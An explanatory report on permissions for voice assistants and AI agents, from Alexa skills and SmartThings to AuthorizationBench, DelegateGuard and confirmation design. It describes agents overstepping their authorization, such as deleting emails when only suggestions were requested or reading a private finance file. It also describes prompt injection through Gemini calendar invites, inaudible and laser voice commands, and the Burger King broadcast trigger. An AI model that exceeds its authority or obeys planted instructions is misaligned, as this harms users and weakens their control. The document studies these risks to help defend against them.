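Developers could also bypass Alexa's permissions through account linking. In July 2020, Edu and colleagues counted 5,230 skills that used it, twice the number that requested permissions. They linked accounts with 70 of these skills by hand, and 65 requested personal data outside Alexa's permission system. One was GCSE Revision, which helped British pupils prepare for the exams they take at about 16. It requested a name and an email address through Alexa, then a postal address on the linking page.

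Many skills lacked a privacy policy that clearly explained what data they could access. Edu and colleagues compared the policies of 1,758 English-language skills with the permissions those skills requested. The policy covered every permission in 1,010 cases, was vague or incomplete in 306, and was missing, unreachable or silent about the data in 442. Lentzsch and colleagues found that 23.3% of the policies they checked did not fully disclose the data. Their figure is probably lower because Edu and colleagues also counted missing policies and dead links.

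Amazon could not check whether developers followed even a complete policy, because it could not see what happened on their servers. These studies found real skills collecting personal data unnecessarily, and used test skills to show how easily a dishonest developer could have gone further. None of them caught a published skill misusing personal data.

### The same problem in homes and web services

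SmartThings, Samsung's system for connecting locks, lights and sensors, divided access more finely than Alexa did. An app could request specific abilities, such as controlling a lock or reading a battery level. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Earlence Fernandes, Jaeyeon Jung and Atul Prakash, 2016) analyzed the source code of 499 SmartThings apps and compared the operations each app could perform with those it used. More than 55% had access to operations they did not use, because SmartThings granted operations in bundles. An app that only needed to lock a door, for example, could also unlock it.

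SmartThings also gave apps abilities they had not requested. When a user connected an app to a device, the app gained access to everything the device could do. The researchers built an app that requested only battery readings and used it in a test to steal the codes for a door lock. Even a user who read the request carefully could have found it reasonable and approved it without knowing that the app could get the codes.

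IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", runs rules that connect accounts at different companies. A rule might save every photo the user posts to an online folder. To run it, IFTTT holds an access token for each account. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes et al., 2018) explained that these tokens allowed much more than the rules needed. Anyone who broke into IFTTT could have used them to control many people's devices and data at once.

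The researchers built an alternative that used a separate token for each rule, so a stolen token could do only what its rule did. The alternative added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule's running time, reduced the system's capacity by 2.5% and required no extra permission prompts. Narrow permissions were therefore technically practical by 2018, at least when the user had already written down an exact rule.

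### Permission for an application and permission for a task

In all these systems, users granted an application access once, although they had a particular task in mind. Someone who asks for a single drought report has not decided to share an address with the developer for as long as the skill stays enabled, but the permission cannot record whether the user meant to share it for one report or for that whole time.

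Below are two ways to write the permission for the flower order.

| | Standing permission | Permission for this order |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The whole contact list and calendar | The mother's address and birthday |
| Recipient | Anyone | The mother, at that address |
| Purchase | Anything | One order of flowers |
| Amount | Up to the card's limit | $60, including delivery and tax |
| Expiry | When the user remembers to cancel it | After payment, or at the end of her birthday |
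| Use by other agents | No restriction | Only with the same limits or tighter ones |

An honest agent can send the flowers under either permission. The standing permission also lets it buy a $300 bouquet, send it to a former colleague and order another one next month. If the permission covers only this order, software can block all three without judging whether they are good ideas.

Standing permissions make sense when a task recurs and the software only reads information of little value. People who ask for the weather every morning, for example, don't want to approve access to their postal code each time. The case for standing permissions is much weaker for payments, messages and deletions.

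### Do agents keep to the task?

Many agents hold standing permissions and learn the limits of a task only from the user's words. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. None of them mattered, so a test that looked only for harm would miss the problem, which is that she asked only for suggestions and the agent acted without her approval.

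AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in that paper, measures how often agents do this. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each, they recorded the user's request, what would count as completing it and which action went beyond what the agent was authorized to do. They turned each case into a task that an agent could carry out, then created 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the possible harm or the pressure on the agent. Some of the pressures are malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Most are ordinary and come from sources such as the user's settings, old notes, files and messages from other people.

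The agents worked in a sandbox that deliberately left forbidden actions possible, so an agent with access to delete files could delete the wrong ones. Every task could be completed without a forbidden action, and the agent could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any forbidden action it proposed. The results show how well agents follow their instructions when nothing else enforces them. A product that blocks some of these actions would do better.

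The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Each of the 24 configurations attempted all 286 tasks once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A person checked 100 runs without seeing the judging model's verdicts and agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorization.

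| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| **All runs** | **19.2%** |
| Best configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Worst configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Malicious instruction | 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

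Even among the runs that did what the user asked, 19.1% included a forbidden action. Some agents took a forbidden action and still failed the task. For example, when a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In individual configurations it changed the rate by up to about six percentage points in either direction, but none of these changes was statistically significant. A designer therefore can't expect more reasoning to solve the problem.

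The comparison between ordinary pressure and malicious instructions uses 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks. The difference may mean that developers have trained models to resist planted instructions more than to respect the limits of a request. It could also depend on how forceful the researchers made each version. Either way, a defense designed only to detect attackers would miss many of the failures. In 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

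Agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of runs. The lower rate in those runs persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But asking may not have caused the improvement, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easier to notice. The simulated user was also always available and always answered correctly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues go too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. Every task in the benchmark is derived from a known failure and includes a pressure that makes another failure more likely, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. The benchmark also misses some failures, because the judge checked only for forbidden actions specified in advance. The 19.2% rate is most useful as evidence that an instruction alone is a weak limit, even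 for capable models.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Designers can instead have ordinary software enforce the limits of a task. This matters more when agents pass work to each other. The agent with the flower order might ask a second agent to compare florists. If the first agent hands over its own access token, the second can use the payment card too.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, propose permissions that agents can pass on only in a reduced form. Each permission names its holder and purpose and lists the data, operations and destinations it covers. It also limits how many more times agents can pass it on. A new permission must meet these conditions:

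- data(new) ⊆ data(old)
- operations(new) ⊆ operations(old)
- destinations(new) ⊆ destinations(old)
- remaining transfers(new) < remaining transfers(old)

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the left-hand list must also be in the right-hand list. The new purpose must also fall within the old one. The agent comparing florists could therefore receive the delivery address and date without the payment card. If a malicious web page contained an instruction to buy something, the agent would not have permission to do so and could not create that permission itself.

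A program outside the language model checks every proposed action against these lists. In tests with planted instructions, one model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and another did so in 44, but DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In a longer test with 90 runs, it reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if an agent is allowed to send a type of data to a destination that an attacker can read, a check that ignores the data's content and quantity can't prevent a leak. The florist's order form is such a destination, so the agent should never receive the rest of the contact list.

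DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry dates, although its designers say that others could add them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a system that does, giving each agent a short-lived token that works only for that agent. A thief can't use the token elsewhere without also impersonating the agent. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, an attacker who took over a second agent could perform an average of 1.5 of them, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared an ordinary token.

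That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the figure is low mainly due to how small the researchers made each agent's task. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of software. Their review of existing tools is more useful to a designer. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, had no built-in limits on what agents could pass to each other. The Model Context Protocol did better, since it supports short-lived tokens and ties each one to a particular server, but it has no way to narrow a permission when one agent passes it to another. The researchers ran only LangGraph and assessed the rest from code or specifications.

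Users also need to be able to cancel a permission. Suppose a user lets one agent use a florist account, and that agent passes the permission to a second. If the user then cancels the first agent's permission, the second should lose access too, unless the user had also authorized it directly. The software therefore has to record who granted what to whom, because a list of the agents that currently have access wouldn't show whether the second agent got its permission from the user or only from the first agent. The record would also help if the user later disputed a purchase.

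*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make access decisions from a short extract of past events. The two cases in each test pair had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after a cancellation. Four models each got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. They got 15 or 16 right when they were also given the correct decision from a trusted record. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software keep the record and make the decision.

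### From a sentence to exact limits

All of this software needs exact limits before it can start, and nobody has found a reliable way to get them from an ordinary request. DelegateGuard takes its initial permission from templates for known kinds of task. It does not infer the user's intentions from free text, and it can't correct a permission that starts out too broad.

The flower order shows why this is difficult. Its permission in the table above settles questions that the user left open, such as whether the $60 includes delivery and tax. It expires at the end of the birthday, although some people would rather send flowers late than not at all. If the contact list has two addresses for the mother, somebody has to choose one. The software will enforce the limits exactly as written, even if they are so tight that they stop an order the user would have been happy with, or so loose that they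 allow one the user didn't want.

A language model could draft the limits and show them to the user before ordinary software enforces them. It should do this before the agent reads any florist's website, so that text on the site can't influence the draft. This is a better use of the model than relying on it to keep track of the limits throughout the task. But this approach depends on the user reading the draft, and few of the Alexa users in the survey had read even the short descriptions in a permission prompt.

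The draft should therefore be short and, where the request is unclear about money, follow the interpretation that allows less spending. An agent that finds only a $64 bouquet will then have to go back to the user. That takes the user a moment, but under the looser interpretation the agent could spend money the user never agreed to.

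## Checking that the instruction came from the user

Before software applies the limits of a task, it has to establish that the user asked for the task. A $60 limit on a flower order does little good if the order came from a television. An assistant that listens through a microphone can activate when nobody addressed it, misrecognize what was said, or carry out a command from someone who has no right to give it. Fixing one of these failures often doesn't fix the others. For example, a better wake-word detector would still respond to a burglar who said "Alexa" clearly.

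### Waking when nobody called

Two teams measured accidental waking in 2020, and both relied heavily on television. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of 12 shows to seven smart speakers running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Cortana. The speakers sat in a cabinet insulated from outside noise, and the shows played at about the volume of casual conversation. A camera recorded the lights that come on when a speaker is listening. Each time one lit up, the researchers searched the subtitles for the wake word and counted a false activation if it wasn't there. They played the full set twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

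The highest rate measured was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. At that rate, a family that spoke 10,000 words a day near the speaker would set it off once or twice a day. Most false activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record a few sentences.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped over each smart speaker's indicator light. They played 13 samples of 24 hours each, drawn from television shows, newscasts and recordings that speech researchers use, including one of dinner parties. They played every sample twice and replayed each possible accidental activation ten times. They excluded any case in which someone had said the wake word or a related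 word, such as "Alexander". These are their counts for the English wake words.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer (an alternative for Alexa) | 80 |
| Amazon (an alternative for Alexa) | 67 |
| Echo (an alternative for Alexa) | 43 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

Many of the triggers were phrases that sound like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa and "a city" woke Siri. Six hours of recorded noise without speech woke none of the assistants, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa.

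Apple's HomePod did best among the English-language smart speakers in the second study but poorly in the first, where it woke falsely 51 times, only three fewer than the worst device, although the researchers played it less than half as much audio. The studies used different shows, but the difference in methods may matter more. Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that recurred in at least one of ten replays, while most of the false activations that Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of their repeated tests. Requiring a trigger to recur could therefore have excluded many of the HomePod's false activations. Neither study is a good guide to which speaker to buy, but both show that accidental waking was common.

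Amazon had already added a second check, on its servers, in May 2017. Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of an Echo. A small recognizer on the device gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the wake word. If the score is above 0.57, the device turns on its light and starts uploading audio. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call, which makes both correct and accidental activations more likely. A more powerful recognizer on Amazon's servers then examines the same sound. If it finds no wake word, the server ends the upload after one or two seconds.

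The second recognizer wrongly accepted roughly half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's servers did much better, accepting only 8 of Cortana's nearly 200. So although the Cortana speaker had the worst microphone software, it was one of the least likely to act on a mistake. A designer comparing products should therefore count the false activations that pass both checks, because a command that goes through does far more harm than a light that comes on for a second.

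### How a conversation in Portland reached Seattle

In 2018 one such activation ended with Alexa sending a recording of a couple talking at home to one of the husband's employees. The wife, a Portland, Oregon, woman identified only as Danielle, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the employee had phoned from Seattle and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. They didn't believe him until he mentioned that they had been discussing hardwood floors.

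Amazon investigated and gave this sequence of events:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke.
2. Alexa interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched some of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa said the name and asked if it was right. It then interpreted more of the conversation as "right".

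The employee got the recording because Alexa had matched his name. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* put the number of mistakes at five or more, perhaps because Alexa also mistook the talk about floors for the message.

Danielle disputed part of this account, saying the device never told her aloud that it was about to send anything. Amazon said Alexa had spoken twice. Both could be telling the truth if the volume was low or the couple were talking over it. The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute, which matters because people can't object to a spoken question they don't hear.

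Amazon called the incident extremely rare. But the year before, according to WHYY, a man in North Carolina had said that his Echo sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, two members of the Senate's privacy subcommittee, sent Amazon's chief executive questions about the case (Fleishman, 2018, *Senators Demand Answers From Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos About Alexa Mishap*). In their letter, they expressed concern that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed" (quoted in GigaLaw, *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*). By Amazon's own account, they were right. Alexa is supposed to ask for a recipient, ask for confirmation and send the message once it hears a yes, and it followed all of these steps but acted on the wrong words.

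### Why asking again didn't help

Asking for confirmation looks like strong protection if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of the four mishearings has a chance of 1 in 100. Multiplied together, they give a chance of 1 in 100 million. But the correct formula for two mistakes, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the last term can be far larger than the chance of B at a random moment. Once Alexa has woken in the middle of a conversation, the same people are still talking, at the same distance from the microphone and over the same background noise. Whatever question Alexa asks, their conversation supplies an answer.

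Ordinary conversation could also easily supply the answers Alexa needed in Portland. People often say "right" to each other, which can pass for a confirmation. If one stretch of conversation in five contains something that sounds like a yes, the confirmation step lets through one unwanted message in five. Asking for the recipient adds little protection when the contact list is long, because stray sounds are then more likely to match a name.

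Rare events also add up across many devices, so a problem that one customer would almost never see can come up every week for the company. If ten million speakers each woke falsely once a day, and one false activation in a million led to an unwanted message, ten households a day would have Danielle's experience. These numbers are illustrative, but Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa.

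A better check would use a channel that the original mistake can't affect. Alexa could have shown the message on the owner's phone and sent it only after the owner tapped to approve it. The couple's conversation could not have given that approval by accident. Tapping is less convenient than speaking, especially for a cook with dough on both hands, so requiring it would be absurd for setting a timer but reasonable for sending a recording of someone's living room to a colleague.

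### Guests, children and television

Early smart speakers responded to anyone within earshot and used the owner's linked accounts to do it, so even perfect speech recognition wouldn't have kept them from acting on the wrong person's commands. A child could order a toy, and a television presenter who repeated the story could set off other people's Echos, as Fortune's *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (2017) reported. In 2016 an American radio program about the Echo included sample commands, and at least one listener's thermostat changed its setting.

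In April 2017, Burger King did on purpose what those broadcasters had done by accident. Its 15-second television advertisement ended with an actor saying, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers near a television responded by reading out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper, which Burger King had recently replaced with advertising copy, according to *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017).

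Other people then edited the article too, adding toenail clippings to the list of ingredients. Both the command and the answer now came from strangers, and Google Home had no way to detect that the owner had requested neither.

Google soon blocked the advertisement, but Burger King got around this the same evening by showing slightly different versions. Price, a privacy lawyer, compared the campaign to malware. That seems strong for a question about a hamburger, whose only side effects were an unwanted recording and an irritated family. The comparison is fairer as a warning about how the command reached the speaker, because a speaker connected to a door lock would have received "unlock the front door" the same way.

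Amazon's defense against broadcasts relies on acoustic fingerprints, which are short digital summaries of known sounds. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 of them, mostly for Amazon's own current advertisements, and received about 40 new ones a week. Amazon's servers hold a larger collection. They can also detect a live broadcast when many devices suddenly wake to the same sound, and signal those devices to stop. This works well against national television but gives no protection against a single visitor or a video that one person plays at one speaker, because neither wakes many devices at once.

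### Commands that nobody in the room notices

*DolphinAttack* (2017) showed in tests that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and several other systems could pick up and correctly interpret commands pitched too high for people to hear. Unlike an order from a television, such a command would give a family no audible warning. The attacker's equipment had to be within about two metres of the device, so the attacker would have needed to be in the room or to have left something there.

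Light can carry commands much further. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues found that a microphone can respond to a suitably controlled beam of light as though it were sound. They sent commands to devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal from up to 110 metres away, sometimes from another building. The light passed through clear glass windows but needed an unobstructed path to the microphone, so moving a speaker away from the window would defeat the attack.

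Both papers describe experiments, and neither reports that a criminal had used the method on a customer. A burglar usually has easier ways into a house than aiming a laser from across the street. The more practical finding, from Sugawara and colleagues, is that devices often did not check who was speaking, even before opening a lock. That weakness would help someone shouting through the letterbox as much as someone with a laser. Requiring a PIN for the lock protects against both, unless somebody overhears the PIN.

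### Recognizing the speaker's voice

Google and Amazon both added a way to tell users apart in 2017. From April, up to six people could connect their accounts to one Google Home, so that each would hear their own calendar and playlists (Hamel, 2017, *Tomato, tomahto. Google Home now supports multiple users*). Alexa followed in October. Customers set up a voice profile by reading ten phrases to the Alexa app, according to VentureBeat.

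The software turns each of these recordings into a list of numbers that describes the voice, called an embedding, and averages the embeddings into a profile. When somebody speaks, it makes a new embedding and compares it with every profile in the household. If the closest profile matches well enough, the software identifies the speaker as that person. Otherwise it treats the speaker as a guest. A stricter threshold rejects more guests but also more family members, for instance when they have a cold.

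None of this stops a smart speaker from waking when a guest says "Alexa". The profile affects only what happens next. Most phones, though, have one owner, and Apple designed the iPhone to wake only for its owner's "Hey Siri". Apple's account of that system is one of the few in which a company gives complete error rates for a product. The other figures below come from research.

| System and test | Accepts the wrong person | Rejects or confuses the right one |
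|---|---|---|
| Apple, one owner | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Amazon research, two random voices | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Amazon research, seven similar voices | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Same seven, after training on the household | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| *HyVox*, 20 voices, threshold set for two | 32.1% | 5.8% |

The Amazon rows come from *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021). They built artificial households from a public collection of recordings, cut each recording to two seconds, and set the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common. Similar voices are the realistic case, because relatives tend to share an accent and speak in the same rooms. Training a small extra model on each household roughly halved the errors on real Alexa customers' recordings too. However, Tan and colleagues reported only the relative improvement,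 so the actual error rate in customers' homes is unknown.

*HyVox* (2026) describes a low-power research prototype. The result shows why a fixed threshold is a bad idea, even though few homes have 20 residents. Each additional profile makes it more likely that a guest's voice will resemble one of them.

A 3% error rate is low enough for choosing a playlist but too high for controlling access. If each attempt were independent, a stranger who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting in. In reality, most strangers would fail every time, while the owner's sister might succeed whenever she tried, so the check might not protect an owner who needed to keep her out. A voice also isn't a secret, since anyone can record it and software can now imitate it from a short sample.

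Google and Amazon differed on how far to trust this technology. When Google launched its version, it advised users not to rely on it for security, MacRumors (2017) reported. Amazon let a recognized voice shop without the usual confirmation code, according to Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa can recognize the voices of multiple users* (2017). Google's position was the better one, though it didn't always follow its own advice. For several years its app let people unlock Android phones by voice, with a warning that a similar voice or a recording might also unlock them. 9to5Google later found that Google was phasing out the feature.

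Google still warns on a help page that someone with a voice like the user's might be able to send an email or see the calendar. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how customers can restrict voice orders to chosen members of the household, but the restriction doesn't cover e-books, videos or payments through Amazon Pay. Parents who turned on the restriction to control a child's spending could easily miss these exceptions.

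### What better hearing has fixed

Typing removes the first two failures, because nobody activates an agent accidentally by typing to it and the words arrive as the user wrote them. The agent can also usually identify the account it is serving, because the user has unlocked a phone or signed in. A colleague can still give it orders from an unlocked laptop, just as they could send email from one.

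People who talk to their agents have gained less. Google now uses the same voice matching for "Hey Google" with Gemini, so it still needs a threshold for telling owners from guests. Speech recognition has improved a great deal. By 2020, researchers at Facebook had built wav2vec 2.0, which got only 1.8% of words wrong on clean recordings of people reading books aloud and 3.3% on more difficult ones. Error rates will be higher in kitchens, where speech is harder to recognize.

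Even a very low error rate per word can produce a noticeable error rate per request. "Send my mother flowers for her birthday, for no more than sixty dollars" has 13 words. At an error rate of 1.8% per word, and with independent errors, about one such request in five would contain a mistake. Most mistakes would be harmless, and a language model can often correct them from context, such as "flours" for "flowers". But context wouldn't show whether the user said "sixteen" or "sixty", because both are plausible limits. Showing the amount in writing would let the user catch that error before it mattered.

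### Instructions inside the material an agent reads

The third failure has become harder to prevent. An older assistant might read a calendar entry aloud, but it did nothing else with it. An agent uses the entry to decide what to do next, which exposes it to prompt injection. An attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and can do this from outside the house without a microphone or laser.

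A calendar is easy for an attacker to reach because people accept invitations from strangers. In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a series of tests in which they sent calendar invitations containing hidden instructions to users of Google's Gemini. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about the week's events. Gemini then read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar and followed the instructions. The researchers used this to switch off lights, open shutters and start a boiler in a home they had set up for the tests.

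In some tests, the planted instructions were for Gemini to wait until the user typed something routine, such as "thanks". That reply then served as the go-ahead, much as a stray "right" had done in Portland. The tests harmed no customers. Google received the findings in February and added defenses, including more requests for confirmation, before the researchers published them.

Current models resist planted instructions far more often in some tests than in others. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in fewer than a fifth of the runs with a malicious instruction, while the models in DelegateGuard's tests proposed what the attacker wanted almost every time.

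A low success rate is enough for an attacker. If a model resisted 99% of planted instructions, and 10,000 people asked their agents about calendars containing a malicious invitation, about 100 of the agents would follow the planted instruction. The invitations cost almost nothing to send, and attackers can test different wordings on their own copy of the agent until one works, as Burger King did with its advertisement.

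### Where a microphone has the advantage

A voice carries some evidence of who is speaking, though the error rates show that this evidence is imperfect. The owner's voice and the television's reach the microphone as different sounds, and software can compare them with a voice profile before it acts.

A language model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then whatever the agent's tools have returned, such as emails and web pages. Markers show where each part begins. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's, and this helps. But the model processes the markers in the same way as a malicious sentence in an email or web page, so training makes it tend to follow the user but doesn't guarantee it. An ordinary program can enforce the separation with a rule. For example, when a well-written program looks up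 a customer's name in a database, it sends the command and the name separately, so no name can turn into a command.

The program around the model can still track where each passage came from, because it fetched the passage itself. An email may even carry a signature that proves who sent it. But knowing the source doesn't settle what the agent should do with the contents. If the user's mother really did write, "No lilies this year, please, they make me sneeze," a good agent would take that into account. It would still refuse if her next email asked it to forward her son's bank statements.

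The agent also can't ignore every instruction in what it reads. For example, it has to follow the instruction on a florist's website to choose a delivery date before adding a bouquet to the basket, or it can't buy the flowers. So a rule has to limit what a stranger's text can change. For the flower order, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the order | Who or what may set it |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The user |
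| Address | The user's contact list |
| Maximum price | The user |
| Message on the card | The user |
| Choice of bouquet | The agent, from florists' websites, within the limit |
| Delivery times on offer | The florist's website |
| Any further purchase, message or payment | The user, in a new request |

Ordinary software can enforce most of these rows if it records the source of each value and checks that source before the order goes out. A web page could still cause the agent to buy an ugly bouquet, or an overpriced one at $59, but not to send the flowers to somebody else. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes stop when a human helper would use common sense, for example if the florist's website lists a new name for the mother's street.

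Many developers add a second language model that checks incoming text for attacks. This can stop crude attacks, but a designer who counts it as an independent check repeats Amazon's mistake in Portland, because both models read the same malicious text. Wording that fools one may well fool the other, especially if the same company trained both. A worse check is to ask the agent itself, after it has read the attacker's text, whether the user would approve.

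An approval request can fail in this way too if the agent writes it, because an attacker who controls the agent can influence what the user sees. The user may approve "birthday flowers, $58" while the order form has a different address. The program should therefore fill in the recipient, address and total directly from the order it is about to send.

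## Asking for confirmation before spending money

An approval request with the correct address and total protects the user only if the right person reads it before answering. People are less likely to read requests carefully when they get them often, so a designer has to choose which actions are worth an interruption and what counts as approval. For Alexa purchases, Amazon at first accepted a spoken yes from anyone in the room.

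### The dollhouse orders of January 2017

In January 2017, American news outlets reported that Brooke Neitzel, a six-year-old in Texas, had asked her family's Echo, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" Four pounds of sugar cookies and a dollhouse costing about $160 then arrived at the house, according to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'*.

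The San Diego station CW6 covered the story on January 5. Its presenter, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses too. By February, people were asking the fact-checking site Snopes whether the broadcast had led to hundreds of orders.

Snopes could not confirm any of the purchases. Fortune reported that Patton didn't think any device had completed one, and that the station had heard from only "a handful" of people whose devices had tried. Snopes also repeated the girl's request to two Alexa devices. Neither offered to sell a dollhouse, and one began shuffling songs by the band Bauhaus. Only the word "order" started a purchase, and Alexa then gave the price and waited for a spoken yes. Amazon confirmed that every voice purchase required this confirmation.

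The girl's order is harder to explain. Her mother showed an interviewer the log of the request, in which Alexa appeared to reply that it couldn't find an answer. Snopes also never got Alexa to order two items at once, so the cookies should have needed a separate confirmation. Perhaps the six-year-old kept talking to Alexa and agreed to both offers. If so, the confirmation step worked as Amazon designed it, but the person who confirmed had no authority to spend the money.

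Amazon had turned voice purchasing on by default. Owners could turn it off in the Alexa app or require a four-digit code, and they could return physical goods for free. The table is based on the assumption that the girl said yes.

| Control | The girl's order | Orders set off by the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Turning voice purchasing off | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped them |
| Four-digit code | Would have stopped it, unless she knew the code | Would have stopped them |
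| Spoken yes | Did not stop it | Stopped them, unless somebody near the device said yes |
| Free returns | Would have recovered the money later | Would have recovered the money later |

The code was the best of these for a family that wanted to shop by voice. But like a spoken PIN for a door lock, it stops protecting against unwanted orders once somebody overhears it, and a child who is often in the kitchen will. Free returns help only if somebody notices the mistake and sends the item back.

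### How many owners bought anything

Whether voice purchasing should have been on by default depends partly on how many people used it. In August 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice so far that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not done it again. Amazon disputed the numbers but did not supply others, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018).

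Surveys gave much higher figures. Voicebot's *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) cites its own survey from that May, in which 26% of smart speaker owners said they had used it for shopping. Edison Research found that 17% had ordered a product they hadn't bought before.

The questions probably explain much of the gap, since owners may have counted purchases from earlier years, or counted asking about a product as shopping. The Information's sources said 20% of Alexa users had tried wider shopping commands, such as asking about deals or tracking a parcel. That fits Amazon's reply, quoted by the trade magazine TWICE, that "millions" used Alexa to shop. The 2% figure is the better guide to actual purchases because it reportedly came from Amazon's own records, although it depends on two unnamed people. None of these figures measures how many orders were placed by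 mistake.

By any of these estimates, most owners risked an accidental order because of a feature they didn't use. If Amazon had left purchasing off until an owner first tried to buy something, the few who wanted it would have lost about a minute.

### A rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when software should interrupt its user long before Alexa. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

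The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility, meaning its average value to the user once each outcome is weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility = p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

The following values are invented to show how the rule works. Doing nothing counts as zero.

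| Option | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 | −10 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose p is the probability that the user wants a purchase, a wanted purchase is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −10, and asking first subtracts 0.1. On average, buying without asking is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Asking is worth 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p), or p − 0.1. The two are equal when p is 0.99, so the software should buy without asking only if it is more than 99% sure the user wants the purchase. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1.

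If the user can undo the action, so that a mistake does 1 unit of damage instead of 10, acting is worth 2p − 1 and is better than asking when p is above 90%. In both cases a question takes away 0.1 units of value, and the software should skip it only when the expected damage from a mistake is smaller than that. Making an action easy to undo therefore also reduces the number of questions the software needs to ask.

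For the flower order, the agent might find a bouquet for $58, including delivery and tax, and be 95% sure that the user would want it. If the florist allows free cancellation until the next day, the agent could order the bouquet and notify the user. If the delivery van leaves in ten minutes, leaving little time to cancel, the agent should ask first. Ordering before asking also requires the user to see the notification in time to cancel, which they may not do if they are asleep.

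The $64 bouquet is different because the user set a $60 limit. Horvitz's rule is for cases where the software is unsure what the user wants, so it doesn't justify exceeding that limit, even though an agent might calculate that 99.5% of people wouldn't mind paying another $4. The limit should determine which options the agent may compare, and above $60 the only options are to ask or do nothing.

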